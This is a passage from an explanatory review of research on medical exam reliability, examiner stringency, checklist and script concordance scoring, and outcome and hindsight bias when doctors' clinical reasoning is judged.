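These percentages divide up only the "main effects", meaning differences that hold across the whole exam, such as one candidate being better than another at everything. They leave out case specificity, where a candidate is strong on hearts but weak on nerves. They also leave out chance, and examiners who are harsh only about communication or who dislike one particular candidate. The 87% is therefore not a reliability coefficient, and McManus and colleagues warn against using their estimates to calculate one.

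By the study's own margin of error, a candidate who scored exactly 41 had a true score between 35 and 47, with 95% confidence, and the omitted effects could make even that range too narrow. Correcting for stringency changed a fail to a pass for some unlucky candidates, but many others near the pass mark could have had a different result with different patients.

Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, shows what the picture looks like with the remaining variation included. The exam was PLAB2, which doctors trained abroad take to work in the UK's National Health Service. It has 18 stations, each with one examiner who gives up to 12 points for gathering information, managing the patient and interpersonal skills. Homer analysed 313,593 station scores from 17,604 candidates and 862 examiners:

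| Source | Share of all variation in station scores | Share of main effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.4% | 34% |
| Examiner | 15.9% | 47% |
| Station | 5.7% | 17% |
| Sitting of the exam | 0.5% | 1% |
| Everything else | 66.5% | left out |

The second column shows the PLAB2 figures recalculated without the residual, which makes them roughly comparable to those for PACES. The candidates' share triples but is still far below 87%, so the two exams differ for other reasons too.

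The imbalance was even greater in an exam of medical students' communication skills. Faherty, Counihan and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, cite a finding that examiner stringency accounted for 44% of the variation and student ability for only 10.3%. These figures are also shares of main effects. Adjusting for stringency and the other sources of error would have changed about 11% of the students' results, compared with about 4% in PACES.

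Part of the contrast probably comes from the candidates, since students on the same course may differ as little from one another as the Canadian physical therapy students did. McManus and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that examiners may take more care when they know a colleague is marking the same performance. These studies don't test either explanation directly. At a minimum, the 12% from PACES is a poor guide to exams with single examiners.

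### Correcting for stringency

Exam boards could adjust each candidate's marks statistically, but this needs data from several sittings and examiners whose habits don't change. McManus and colleagues advise against telling harsh examiners ("hawks") and lenient ones ("doves") to change how they mark, because an examiner who starts to compensate becomes harder to correct for. They prefer to pair a hawk with a dove, so that the board can use the raw marks and candidates can understand how it reached the result.

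They also argued that stringency can be measured only if a station has two examiners. Homer measured it with one per station, because examiners and stations recurred in different combinations across 442 sittings. But examiners seldom marked the same station twice, so Homer could not separate effects such as one examiner's harshness on one type of case.

Homer's correction unexpectedly lowered the average pass mark, from 46.8% to 43.7%. In the method Homer studied, each examiner gives a candidate both points and an overall grade. A line is fitted through the points and grades, and the pass mark is the score it predicts for a "borderline" grade. Errors in the grades flatten the line, which raises the predicted score at the low end, where the borderline grade is. Inconsistent examiners had therefore made the exam harder to pass for everyone, including candidates who were not marked by hawks.

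All these corrections move marks towards the average examiner, which is fair to candidates but does not show whether the average is right. If the hawks notice dangerous reasoning that other examiners miss, correcting for their severity also discards their better judgement. To test this, researchers would need a measure of the candidates that does not depend on the examiners.

### How long an exam has to be

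Exam boards mostly plan in hours, so *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compared methods by the reliability they reach in a given time. The figures below come from a later version of that comparison, in *The assessment of Profesional Competence* (van der Vleuten, 2018), and differ from the originals by at most 0.02.

| Exam | What the candidate does | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
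|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient management problems | Works through long written simulations | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Oral exam | Answers questions about patient cases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OSCE | Moves between short simulated encounters | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Long case | Sees a real patient unobserved, then answers questions | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Each row rests on a single study, and the studies used different designs, so the table can't show which method is best. The values for longer exams match what the formula predicts from the one-hour figure, and they show what would happen if the additional cases behaved like the first ones.

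Long cases and oral exams can be as reliable as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) if they sample as many patients and examiners. Medical schools introduced the OSCE because they distrusted the older exams as subjective, and they expected standard tasks and checklists to make marks reliable. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that the OSCE's real advantage was that it moved students quickly past many patients and examiners. A traditional exam with one long case and one pair of examiners is less reliable, however good the examiners are. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, put the minimum at three to four hours of testing for any method.

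Many real exams fall short. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies. The average reliability across stations was 0.66 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.70). Scores were more reliable in exams with more stations and in exams with more examiners per station, which suggests that a second examiner is worth having where a board can afford one. PLAB2, with 18 stations, had a reliability of 0.75 for ranking candidates and 0.68 for judging them all against the same standard.

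Brannick and colleagues also found that scores were more consistent across items within a station (0.78) than across stations. This seems to contradict the Canadian written exams, where most of the inconsistency was within cases. One possible reason is that a single examiner fills in the whole sheet for an OSCE station, so some of the consistency within a station may come from the examiner rather than the student.

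### How much of this is about reasoning?

PACES, PLAB2 and most OSCEs test clinical skill broadly, including how candidates examine patients and talk to them, so a low mark may have nothing to do with reasoning. Patient management problems were meant to test reasoning directly, but the short written cases that largely replaced them mostly test decisions. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth explain that a decision usually has one or a few defensible answers, so it can be marked against a fixed answer key. Good reasoning can take several routes, which means someone has to judge it.

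Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017), in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, tested an oral exam in which examiners judge students' reasoning. At an Australian osteopathy school, 15 students each went through five ten-minute stations. At each one, an examiner revealed a patient's history in three stages and asked what the student made of it, which diagnoses were possible and why, and what would change if the patient were older or of the other sex. The examiners had a training manual, a video and a 90-minute session beforehand.

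The coefficient was 0.53, and Vaughan and colleagues calculated that the exam would need 18 stations to reach 0.80. That is three hours of questioning, close to the estimates for broader exams. Differences between students accounted for under 10% of the variation in individual marks, and differences between examiners accounted for about 18%. Another 21% came from students doing better with some examiners than with others.

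Those last two figures are hard to interpret because each examiner used only one case. A harsh examiner would look the same in the data as a difficult case, and a student's dislike of one examiner would look the same as ignorance of one condition. The examiners also taught at the school and knew the students. Vaughan and colleagues recommend having the same examiners repeat the exam with different cases, which would begin to separate the effects of examiners from those of cases. The estimate that a dependable verdict on reasoning would take 18 stations is rough, because the study had only 15 volunteers.

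## Do better reasoners get higher marks for reasoning?

Better reasoners often get higher marks, but not reliably. On some well-known tests, experienced doctors have scored below students. Researchers check a test's validity by giving it to people who should differ in how well they reason. If the marks measure reasoning, practising doctors should score higher than students, and candidates who reach the right diagnosis should score higher than those who miss it. Several tests failed this check because they gave marks for thoroughness, and experienced doctors are selective.

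### Marks for thoroughness

The clearest failures came from patient management problems, the paper simulations that licensing bodies once relied on. Candidates chose each action from a printed list and immediately learned the result. A panel of experts had weighted every option, so candidates gained points for choosing useful options and avoiding harmful ones. Daniel and colleagues report that studies have produced conflicting results on whether these scores separate people at different levels of training. On some problems and with some scoring formulas, medical students outscored more experienced physicians.

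The usual explanation is that experts take fewer steps. An experienced doctor often suspects the right diagnosis after a few questions, and then mainly asks about things that would confirm it or rule it out. A student who does not yet know which findings matter asks about everything. In this invented problem, four actions decide the diagnosis and earn 3 points each, while 14 routine ones earn 1 point each:

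| | Experienced doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive actions chosen | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Routine actions chosen | 3 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Score on the full list (maximum 26) | 15 | 22 |
| Score on the decisive actions only (maximum 12) | 12 | 9 |

The student scores 7 points higher despite missing something the diagnosis depended on. Tripling the weight of the decisive actions didn't prevent this, because there were so many routine ones. The printed list also helps the student, who may recognise a useful test on it without being able to think of that test on a ward.

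The experienced doctors may have scored low because the test was flawed, but they may also have forgotten things or taken less care over an exam that could not affect their careers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure both the steps people take and the diagnoses they reach.

### What changes with training

Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem‐solving by medical students*, did this with simulated patients instead of paper. They tested randomly selected students from three classes and a comparison group of doctors. They also tested 22 students every year, from before their hospital placements until their first year after graduation. Each person examined a simulated patient, then watched a video of the encounter and described what they had been thinking. The researchers coded these accounts into several measures of the reasoning process and scored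 the encounter's outcome in four ways.

Diagnoses and treatment plans improved with training, but most measures of the reasoning process were unrelated to training. The one exception was a score for the content of the diagnoses the student considered, which rose with training and correlated with better outcomes. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that the reasoning process stays much the same from the start of medical school until practice.

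The process measures may have been too crude to detect a real improvement. A single encounter is also a noisy sample of ability, although it was enough to show that outcomes had improved. Either way, an examiner using those measures could not have told the students from the doctors. It was more informative to check whether someone considered the right diseases, which depends heavily on medical knowledge.

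In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka looked for a general reasoning skill by comparing physicians whom colleagues had named as outstanding diagnosticians with physicians who had no such reputation. They could not reliably tell the two groups apart by how they worked through problems. Reputation is a weak standard of expertise, so the colleagues may have named the wrong people. But this result, together with the finding that success on one case is a poor predictor of success on the next, persuaded many researchers to stop looking for a general skill.

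This makes it harder to grade reasoning separately from knowledge. If experts and novices use the same general method, marking only the method will barely distinguish them. Examiners can find differences by marking whether the candidate thought of the right diseases and looked for the right evidence, but they must know the case well to do so.

### Checklists and overall ratings

OSCE examiners, who watch candidates with simulated patients, can likewise tick off actions on a checklist or rate the whole performance on a scale. Hodges and colleagues compared the two methods in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999). Fourteen students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family physicians each conducted two 15-minute interviews with simulated patients. An examiner scored each interview using both a yes-or-no checklist and overall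 ratings.

The practising physicians received the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they diagnosed the patients. The study therefore shows that the two kinds of mark can rank the same people in opposite orders, without showing which order is right. The result fits the idea that checklists penalise efficient experts, though many teachers took it as proof.

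Overall ratings could also rise with experience for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. An examiner can often tell a family physician from a student within a minute, and may expect better reasoning from the physician. Daniel and colleagues warn that overall judgements of case presentations can be swayed by fluency, confidence and style, which probably improve with practice whether or not the reasoning does.

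If one examiner fills in both forms in a comparison like this, ticking the checklist first can influence the overall rating. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) had avoided this problem in *The risks of thoroughness* by having examiners use a checklist for 39 students and a single overall rating per station for 57 others, across the same eight stations. The two methods were equally reliable across raters and across stations, and their scores correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. This undercuts the belief that checklists are more reliable because they look more objective. But the students were all finishing their pre-clinical studies, so the experiment could not show which method recognises expertise.

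Wood and Pugh thought teachers had based a "doctrine" on only two psychiatry stations, where ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. They looked for the same pattern in three sittings of a nine-station exam for doctors in their first to fourth years of specialist training in internal medicine. Only one of the 27 stations showed it. At 13 stations, ratings and checklist scores rose equally. The other 13 showed neither pattern, so marks did not always rise with training, whichever form the examiner used.

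These results contradict the 1999 study less than they seem to, because even the most senior doctors in the newer study were still in training, while the family physicians in the older one were not. Trainees may become more thorough for several years before they start to skip steps. But the results from the 27 stations do rule out the general claim that a checklist cannot measure growing expertise.

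In the invented problem above, dropping the routine actions put the experienced doctor ahead. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tried the same remedy on a real exam. Faculty at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six simulated cases, with a checklist of about 20 items for each. Four clinicians then picked out the items that helped to distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year students on the full lists and on the shorter ones:

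| | Full checklists | Diagnosis-relevant items only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simulated patients who filled them in (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an average item separated strong students from weak ones | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.504 | 0.533 |

A shorter test is normally less consistent, so the gain in the third row suggests that the extra items were adding noise. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking. The gain in the last row was much smaller. By the usual formula, an exam would still need about 21 cases to reach a coefficient of 0.80, compared with about 24 for the full lists. Better items do little to reduce how much a student's performance varies from case to case. All the students were in the same year, so the study could not test whether experienced doctors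 would have scored higher.

The short written cases that replaced most patient management problems also test only the key decisions. In both kinds of test, someone who knows the disease must decide in advance which steps matter, so a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis by an unusual route may get no credit for it.

### Scoring against a panel of experts

The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000, can give credit for more than one answer to the same question. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives one new finding, and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Other items use the same format for a proposed test or treatment. A panel of experienced clinicians has already answered every item, and candidates earn credit according to how many panel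 members chose the same answer.

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with a severe headache, and the diagnosis under consideration is bleeding around the brain. The new finding is that she has had similar headaches every month for years. Fifteen invented experts answer like this:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| −1, less likely | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
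| 0, no change | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| +1, more likely | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| +2, much more likely | 0 | 0 |

The panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and each of the others earns a fraction of it. Advocates of the test argue that experienced clinicians often read the same uncertain evidence differently, so an exam that accepts only one reading would misrepresent medicine. They also expect candidates with better illness scripts to answer more like the panel.

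Scores tend to rise with experience. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, gave the same 40 questions to three groups in Australia. The 105 final-year medical students averaged 64.9%, the 19 junior doctors training in general practice 68.4%, and the 13 experienced general practitioners 70.4%. Only the difference between the students and the experienced practitioners was statistically significant. Across five cohorts of students, the average rose from 64.0% in the third year to 68.9% in the fourth, about half a standard deviation.

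The three groups' scores overlapped heavily, and experience accounted for about 8% of the variation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would outscore a randomly chosen experienced practitioner about one time in four. The students had some advantages, since they had practised the format and the exam counted towards their degree. At another Australian university, sixth-year students scored significantly lower than fifth-year students, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the older students' lack of practice with the test. If so, familiarity with the format can affect scores more than a year of clinical training does.

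### Can candidates game the scale?

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013), Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage raised three objections. The first was that the scoring creates logical inconsistencies. In the headache item, a candidate earns some credit for deciding that the old headaches make bleeding less likely, and some for deciding that they make it more likely. The two readings can't both be right, and the scoring doesn't show whether the lone expert who chose +1 had a good reason or made a mistake.

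Lineberry and colleagues' second objection was that claims of acceptable reliability were premature. Most studies had reported only how consistent candidates' scores were across items. They generally had not examined whether a different panel would have produced a different key, or whether candidates would score the same if they sat the test again.

The third and most damaging objection was that candidates can gain simply by being cautious, because answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. When Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one published exam, they found that candidates could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. A candidate who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most candidates who used the scale as intended. Two candidates who reason equally well could therefore get different marks because one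 is more willing to give a strong answer.

Advocates of the test responded with their own simulation, which *The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018) discusses. Candidates who guessed randomly scored at least 2.1 standard deviations below the average, but those who answered 0 to every item could score as high as 0.7 standard deviations below it. This is less alarming than the earlier reanalysis, but it would still put someone who knows no medicine ahead of about a quarter of the candidates, again assuming a bell curve. The advocates proposed limiting the number of items for which 0 is the best answer.

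Custers doubts that this would work for long, because students would learn that 0 rarely scores well and start avoiding it. Students are unlikely to answer 0 to everything anyway. More realistically, they would answer the few items they are sure of and put 0 for the rest, which should score well above the simulated figure. Balancing the items more carefully, as Wan and colleagues tried to do in their 40 questions, probably reduces the problem without removing it.

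### How good is the experts' key?

Custers considers gaming a lesser problem than treating the majority view as the truth. Panel members don't have to explain their answers, so a candidate who sides with the minority never learns why that answer lost marks. He also questions whether an exam board can fairly deny credit for an answer that some of its own experts gave. He would keep the test for teaching but stop using it to pass or fail anyone.

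Perdrix (2026), in *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, collected the missing explanations by having 16 physiotherapists answer 21 cases and briefly justify each answer. The study then compared seven ways of filtering the panel's 336 answers before using them as an answer key. One removed answers that were unlikely under a statistical model, given how the expert and the rest of the panel had answered. Three used increasingly strict rules to remove answers that did not fit the expert's own justification, and three combined the two approaches.

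None of the seven strategies made the experts more alike. On an index where 0 means the experts are indistinguishable, the original answers scored 0.44. Removing the statistically surprising answers raised the index to 0.99, so the experts were further apart, and the best of the other strategies left it at 0.44. There may have been little room for improvement, because these physiotherapists had similar training and already agreed closely. In an earlier study of 50 experts who disagreed more, removing some answers did bring them closer together.

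The justifications revealed problems that the statistical model missed. Thirty-seven answers (11%) did not clearly match the reason the expert gave. In 20 of these, the justification was only incomplete, which leaves 17 (5%) with better evidence of a mismatch. The model flagged 11 answers, only 3 of which were among the 37. It flagged none of the six clearest mismatches, in which the expert's reason contradicted the answer or the expert admitted they could not justify it.

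One physiotherapist had the opposite problem. The justifications matched the answers, but the answers to five cases differed sharply from everyone else's. Two researchers independently judged all five answers wrong. Perdrix recommends combining both methods, since the explanation can show what went wrong in the answers that the statistics flag. Adding more experts to a panel would reduce the effect of such errors on the overall result, but would not reveal them.

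### Do the answers reflect sound reasoning?

The same question applies to candidates, since a number on a scale doesn't reveal how someone arrived at it. Wan, Tor and Hudson, in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students write down their reasoning before choosing each answer in an online practice test. This produced 2,695 answers to 38 items. One of the researchers compared each explanation with the panel's reasoning:

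| Credit earned | Answers | Explanation matched the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 had sound reasoning (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | 696 had sound reasoning (99.4%) |
| None | 315 | 312 had faulty reasoning (99.0%) |

This agreement is much closer than in the German study of computer-based cases, where 7% of correct diagnoses came with a wrong explanation. Some of it probably comes from this study's design. One person did all the coding, so the study has no measure of how reliable the judgements of reasoning were. The team had also changed or dropped every item on which the panel was badly split, which is sensible test construction but removed the most uncertain cases, the ones the format was invented for. An earlier study of paediatric trainees, which Wan and colleagues describe, found sound reasoning behind poor answers as well as wrong reasoning behind good ones.

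One practice item shows how a student can reason sensibly and still get no credit. A 45-year-old man has had upper abdominal pain for three days, and the new finding is that antacids relieve it. Most of the panel thought this made an endoscopy (looking into the stomach with a camera) much less appropriate. Many students considered an endoscopy more appropriate and got no credit. Their scores alone would have made them look like poor reasoners, but their explanations showed that they had assumed the pain kept coming back. The team rewrote the case to state that the man had never had such pain before.

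The table also supports Custers's objection about fairness. The 696 partial-credit answers make up about a quarter of the total, and the researchers judged the reasoning behind them sound. Each still lost marks because more of the experts chose a different answer. Many of the differences between students' scores must therefore reflect which defensible answer they picked. A high score is reasonable evidence that a student thinks like the panel, but a somewhat lower score is only weak evidence that the student reasons worse.

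### Do the marks predict later care?

A stronger test of validity would follow candidates into practice and check whether those with higher marks for reasoning make fewer diagnostic errors. Daniel and colleagues found no meaningful data on whether OSCE scores predict later clinical reasoning. Most of the evidence they describe compares one assessment with another. OSCE scores correlate weakly to moderately with scores on the American certification exam in internal medicine, and weakly with multiple-choice test scores and supervisors' ratings on the wards. The marks supervisors give after watching trainees with real patients correlate weakly to moderately with stage of training, but Daniel and colleagues found little data on the reasoning part of those marks.

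Weak correlations are hard to interpret because unreliable marks lower them. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If an OSCE had a reliability of 0.66, the average in the review by Brannick and colleagues, and ward ratings had a reliability of 0.40, two abilities that correlated at 0.60 would produce scores that correlated at only about 0.31. A study of later practice could include only candidates who passed the licensing exam, because those who fail don't go on to treat patients. Candidates who passed differ less from one another, which would also tend to lower the correlation.

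The link between faults and diagnostic errors in the Dutch hospital records offers only indirect support, because the reviewers found both in the same cases. It does not show that a doctor's marks on one set of patients would predict the doctor's errors on the next set.

Exams also measure how candidates reason when they know someone is watching. Daniel and colleagues expect OSCE performance to be closer to a doctor's best work than to everyday practice, so even a well-designed exam may fail to identify doctors who can reason carefully but often don't.

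## Does knowing how the case turned out change the judgement?

To judge how doctors reason when unobserved, reviewers have to look back at real cases, usually knowing what happened to the patient. That knowledge changes their judgement. In several experiments, doctors read accounts of a colleague's work that were identical except for the patient's outcome. Those who read about a bad outcome gave lower marks and found more errors in the reasoning. The effect was largest when the care was debatable and sometimes disappeared when the care was plainly good.

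Knowing the outcome biases judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable the outcome was. For example, a reviewer who learns that a patient had a blood clot may decide that the clot had looked likely all along. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how likely that result was. A reviewer with this bias may accept that the clot had looked unlikely and still rate the doctor lower because the patient had one.

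### One decision, two endings

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. In the first of its five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

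The students were told to rate the quality of the thinking. They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, successes scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect look smaller.

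The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, or had operated badly. Baron and Hershey therefore ran a version in which the physician who made the decision had no further information and someone else operated. The outcome still affected the ratings, as well as predictions of how competent the physician would be in future. In another experiment, a fair roulette wheel settled money gambles. People rated the decision to take a gamble about 10 points higher, on a 60-point scale, when the gamble paid off.

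In the last experiment, the better decision came with the worse outcome. Students imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, and each red card won them $20 each. The partner could use an ordinary deck, which was half red, or a mystery deck whose mix of colors was unknown. In one condition, the partner drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck was short of red ones, but not after a red card. Yet when the partner drew two red cards, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again, and 1 became less willing. When the partner drew two black cards, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

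Baron and Hershey reported that most people thought they should ignore outcomes. Of the eight students they asked in the first experiment, seven said so and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher ratings to cases that turned out well.

The bias has replicated better than the claim that people think they should disregard outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart operation case to 692 people online, who each saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. But only 44 of 705 respondents said they should definitely or probably disregard the outcome, and those 44 still rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the operation succeeded.

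The difference may be partly because everyone in the newer study had to say whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which could have made the outcome seem relevant. Even so, many people who judge by results may believe that is the right standard. Telling such people to be fair would not change their ratings, because they already think they are.

### Doctors reviewing doctors

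Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether doctors judge care separately from its result. The study used 112 practising anesthesiologists and 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable practice.

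The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when a temporary injury replaced a permanent one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. These changes are in percentage points, so the relative change can be larger. A fall from 60% to 29%, for example, would remove more than half of the "appropriate" ratings. A summary of the study by Caplan and colleagues can therefore mislead when it describes a verdict of substandard care as about 30% more likely after a severe outcome. Every patient in the study was injured, so the figures compare permanent injury with temporary injury, not injury with no injury.

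They also can't show whether the severe injuries made reviewers too harsh or the mild ones made them too lenient. To find out, some reviewers have to judge the care without being told the outcome. Gupta and colleagues included such a group in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), a survey of 587 emergency physicians. Good outcomes raised the ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them. When the care was of middling quality, the outcome could shift its rating by a full grade, such as from "good" to "average".

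Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, gave four of the same cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency specialists. In a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no detectable difference. In the other three, it changed how many physicians called the care adequate:

| Case | Quality the case was written to show | No outcome given | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
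|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 8% | 24% | 5% |

The bad outcome changed physicians' ratings more than the good outcome did in the abdominal pain case, while the good outcome changed them more in the chest pain case. This may simply reflect how much room the ratings had to move. In the abdominal pain case, 84% of physicians already approved of the care, so a good outcome couldn't raise approval much. Only 8% approved in the chest pain case, which left little room for a bad outcome to lower it.

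Plaum and colleagues also measured hindsight bias by asking how likely a bad outcome had been. For the patient with abdominal pain, physicians who did not know the outcome put the chance at 15% on average. Those who had read that the patient's appendix perforated put it at 32%. This bias is a serious problem for anyone who judges a decision by how likely a disease seemed at the time, as the expert panel tried to do for the woman with the obstructed hernia.

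### Finding errors inside the reasoning

A rating of overall care does not directly assess the reasoning. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) came closer by asking 37 physicians to look for cognitive biases (systematic errors in thinking, such as clinging to a first impression). Each physician read eight accounts of how a doctor had investigated a patient's illness, and chose from a list the biases that the doctor had shown. In half the accounts, the ending implied that the doctor's diagnosis was correct, and in the other half, that it was wrong.

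The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, although the reasoning was the same. The increase occurred across the individual biases, which they reported 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

They also disagreed almost completely about which biases were present. The agreement statistic for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so one physician's choice of label barely helped predict another's. According to a summary of the study by Zwaan and colleagues, the physicians were generalists with enough interest in diagnosis to belong to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, the organisation behind the Assessment of Reasoning Tool.

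An invented case suggests why the task is so hard. A man has chest pain after moving furniture, and his doctor diagnoses a strained muscle without ordering tests. If it turns out to be a heart attack, one reader may say the doctor clung to a first impression, another that the doctor stopped looking too early, and a third that the doctor was overconfident. All three labels fit the decision not to order tests. If the pain goes away after two days of rest, the same decision looks efficient. The labels describe the doctor's thinking, which readers mostly have to infer from what the doctor did.

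The reviewers who read the bad ending probably wrote longer lists because they looked for something to blame, and they found different things. The ending might instead have helped them notice real errors that readers of the happy ending missed. But then they should have tended to find the same errors, and their near-zero agreement gives little sign that they did.

The result also casts doubt on the link between faults and errors in the Dutch hospital records. The internists who reviewed those records knew how each case had ended, and they found more than twice as many faults when the diagnosis was wrong. Hindsight could account for much of that gap, since the outcome alone nearly doubled the number of faults found in the experiment. Hindsight probably had less effect in the record review, because the internists worked from an agreed list of steps and could check whether a doctor had ordered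 an electrocardiogram. The experiment also used deliberately ambiguous cases, which leave the most room for bias.

A Dutch experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), shows how the bias could affect a trainee's marks. The researchers asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners to mark six written cases from 1 to 10. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lungs. Depending on the version, the patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because of a clot. Each supervisor saw three cases with good endings and three with bad ones.

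The same reasoning received an average mark of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average it passed in the first case and failed in the second. Supervisors also wrote 31% more negative comments after a bad outcome. Yet whatever the outcome, 97% of the points in their feedback concerned the trainee's process, not the result. An examiner's written feedback can therefore be almost entirely about the reasoning even when the outcome has affected the mark.

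In this study, the trainee made a real mistake in both versions by failing to consider the other diagnosis. The lower mark may have been fairer, in which case the good endings led supervisors to overlook a dangerous omission. The experiment can show that at least one of the two marks was wrong, but not which.

### A survey where the outcome barely mattered

A survey of doctors in Iowa found that the outcome had much less influence. The researchers wanted to know whether courts could ask a random group of physicians about a malpractice case instead of relying on experts hired by each side. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* reports that they wrote one-page summaries of three closed cases, one active case and three variations on the closed ones. The question in each was whether the doctor should have referred the patient or ordered more tests. The answers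 barely changed when the researchers altered the patient's outcome, but changed substantially when they altered the symptoms.

Most respondents considered the care adequate in a case where a patient with unusual symptoms died of a heart attack, but 80% considered it inadequate in a case where a young woman with appendicitis survived a late diagnosis. This comparison is weak evidence because the two cases differ in much more than their outcomes. The altered versions are better evidence, but there were only three. All seven cases also involved a malpractice claim, so respondents probably knew that something had gone wrong whichever version they read.

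The survey question may also have been easier to answer. "Should this patient have seen a specialist?" is about one specific action, and a doctor can answer it by recalling what he or she usually does, whereas a reviewer answering "How good was the care?" has to decide what to count. If this explains the difference, asking about specific actions could reduce the outcome's influence on reviewers' judgements. None of these studies compared the two kinds of question directly, so this explanation remains a guess.

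The Iowa survey also shows how much doctors disagree when they all know the same outcome. In the three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of family physicians said they would have made a different referral decision from the accused doctor. Relias Media also reports that at least 65% of the physicians disagreed with one of the expert witnesses in each closed case. Much of that disagreement would be unavoidable if the two experts gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, because at least half of any group must then disagree with one of them. Most physicians also believed other doctors practised as they did, which is more worrying because an expert witness could sincerely describe a personal habit as the standard of the profession.

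### When an outcome is fair evidence

Reviewers should sometimes take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often knows less than the person who made the decision. If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, we can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. They add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. The outcome is irrelevant to the quality of a decision only when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew.

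Medical records rarely meet that condition. Reviewers found at least one fault in 66% of all the Dutch records and in 82% of those with a diagnostic error. Someone who learned only that the diagnosis was wrong would be justified in raising the estimated chance of a fault from 66% to 82%, or by less if hindsight had inflated the reviewers' findings.

*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* avoids most of that problem because software checked the pathologists' reasoning for mental shortcuts, using preset definitions. The software found at least one shortcut in 51% of the cases the pathologists got wrong and in 21% of those they got right. The outcome is therefore some evidence about the process, at least as those definitions measure it. But the software found no shortcut in almost half of the wrong cases, so a wrong diagnosis is far from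 proof of the kind of bad reasoning it could detect.

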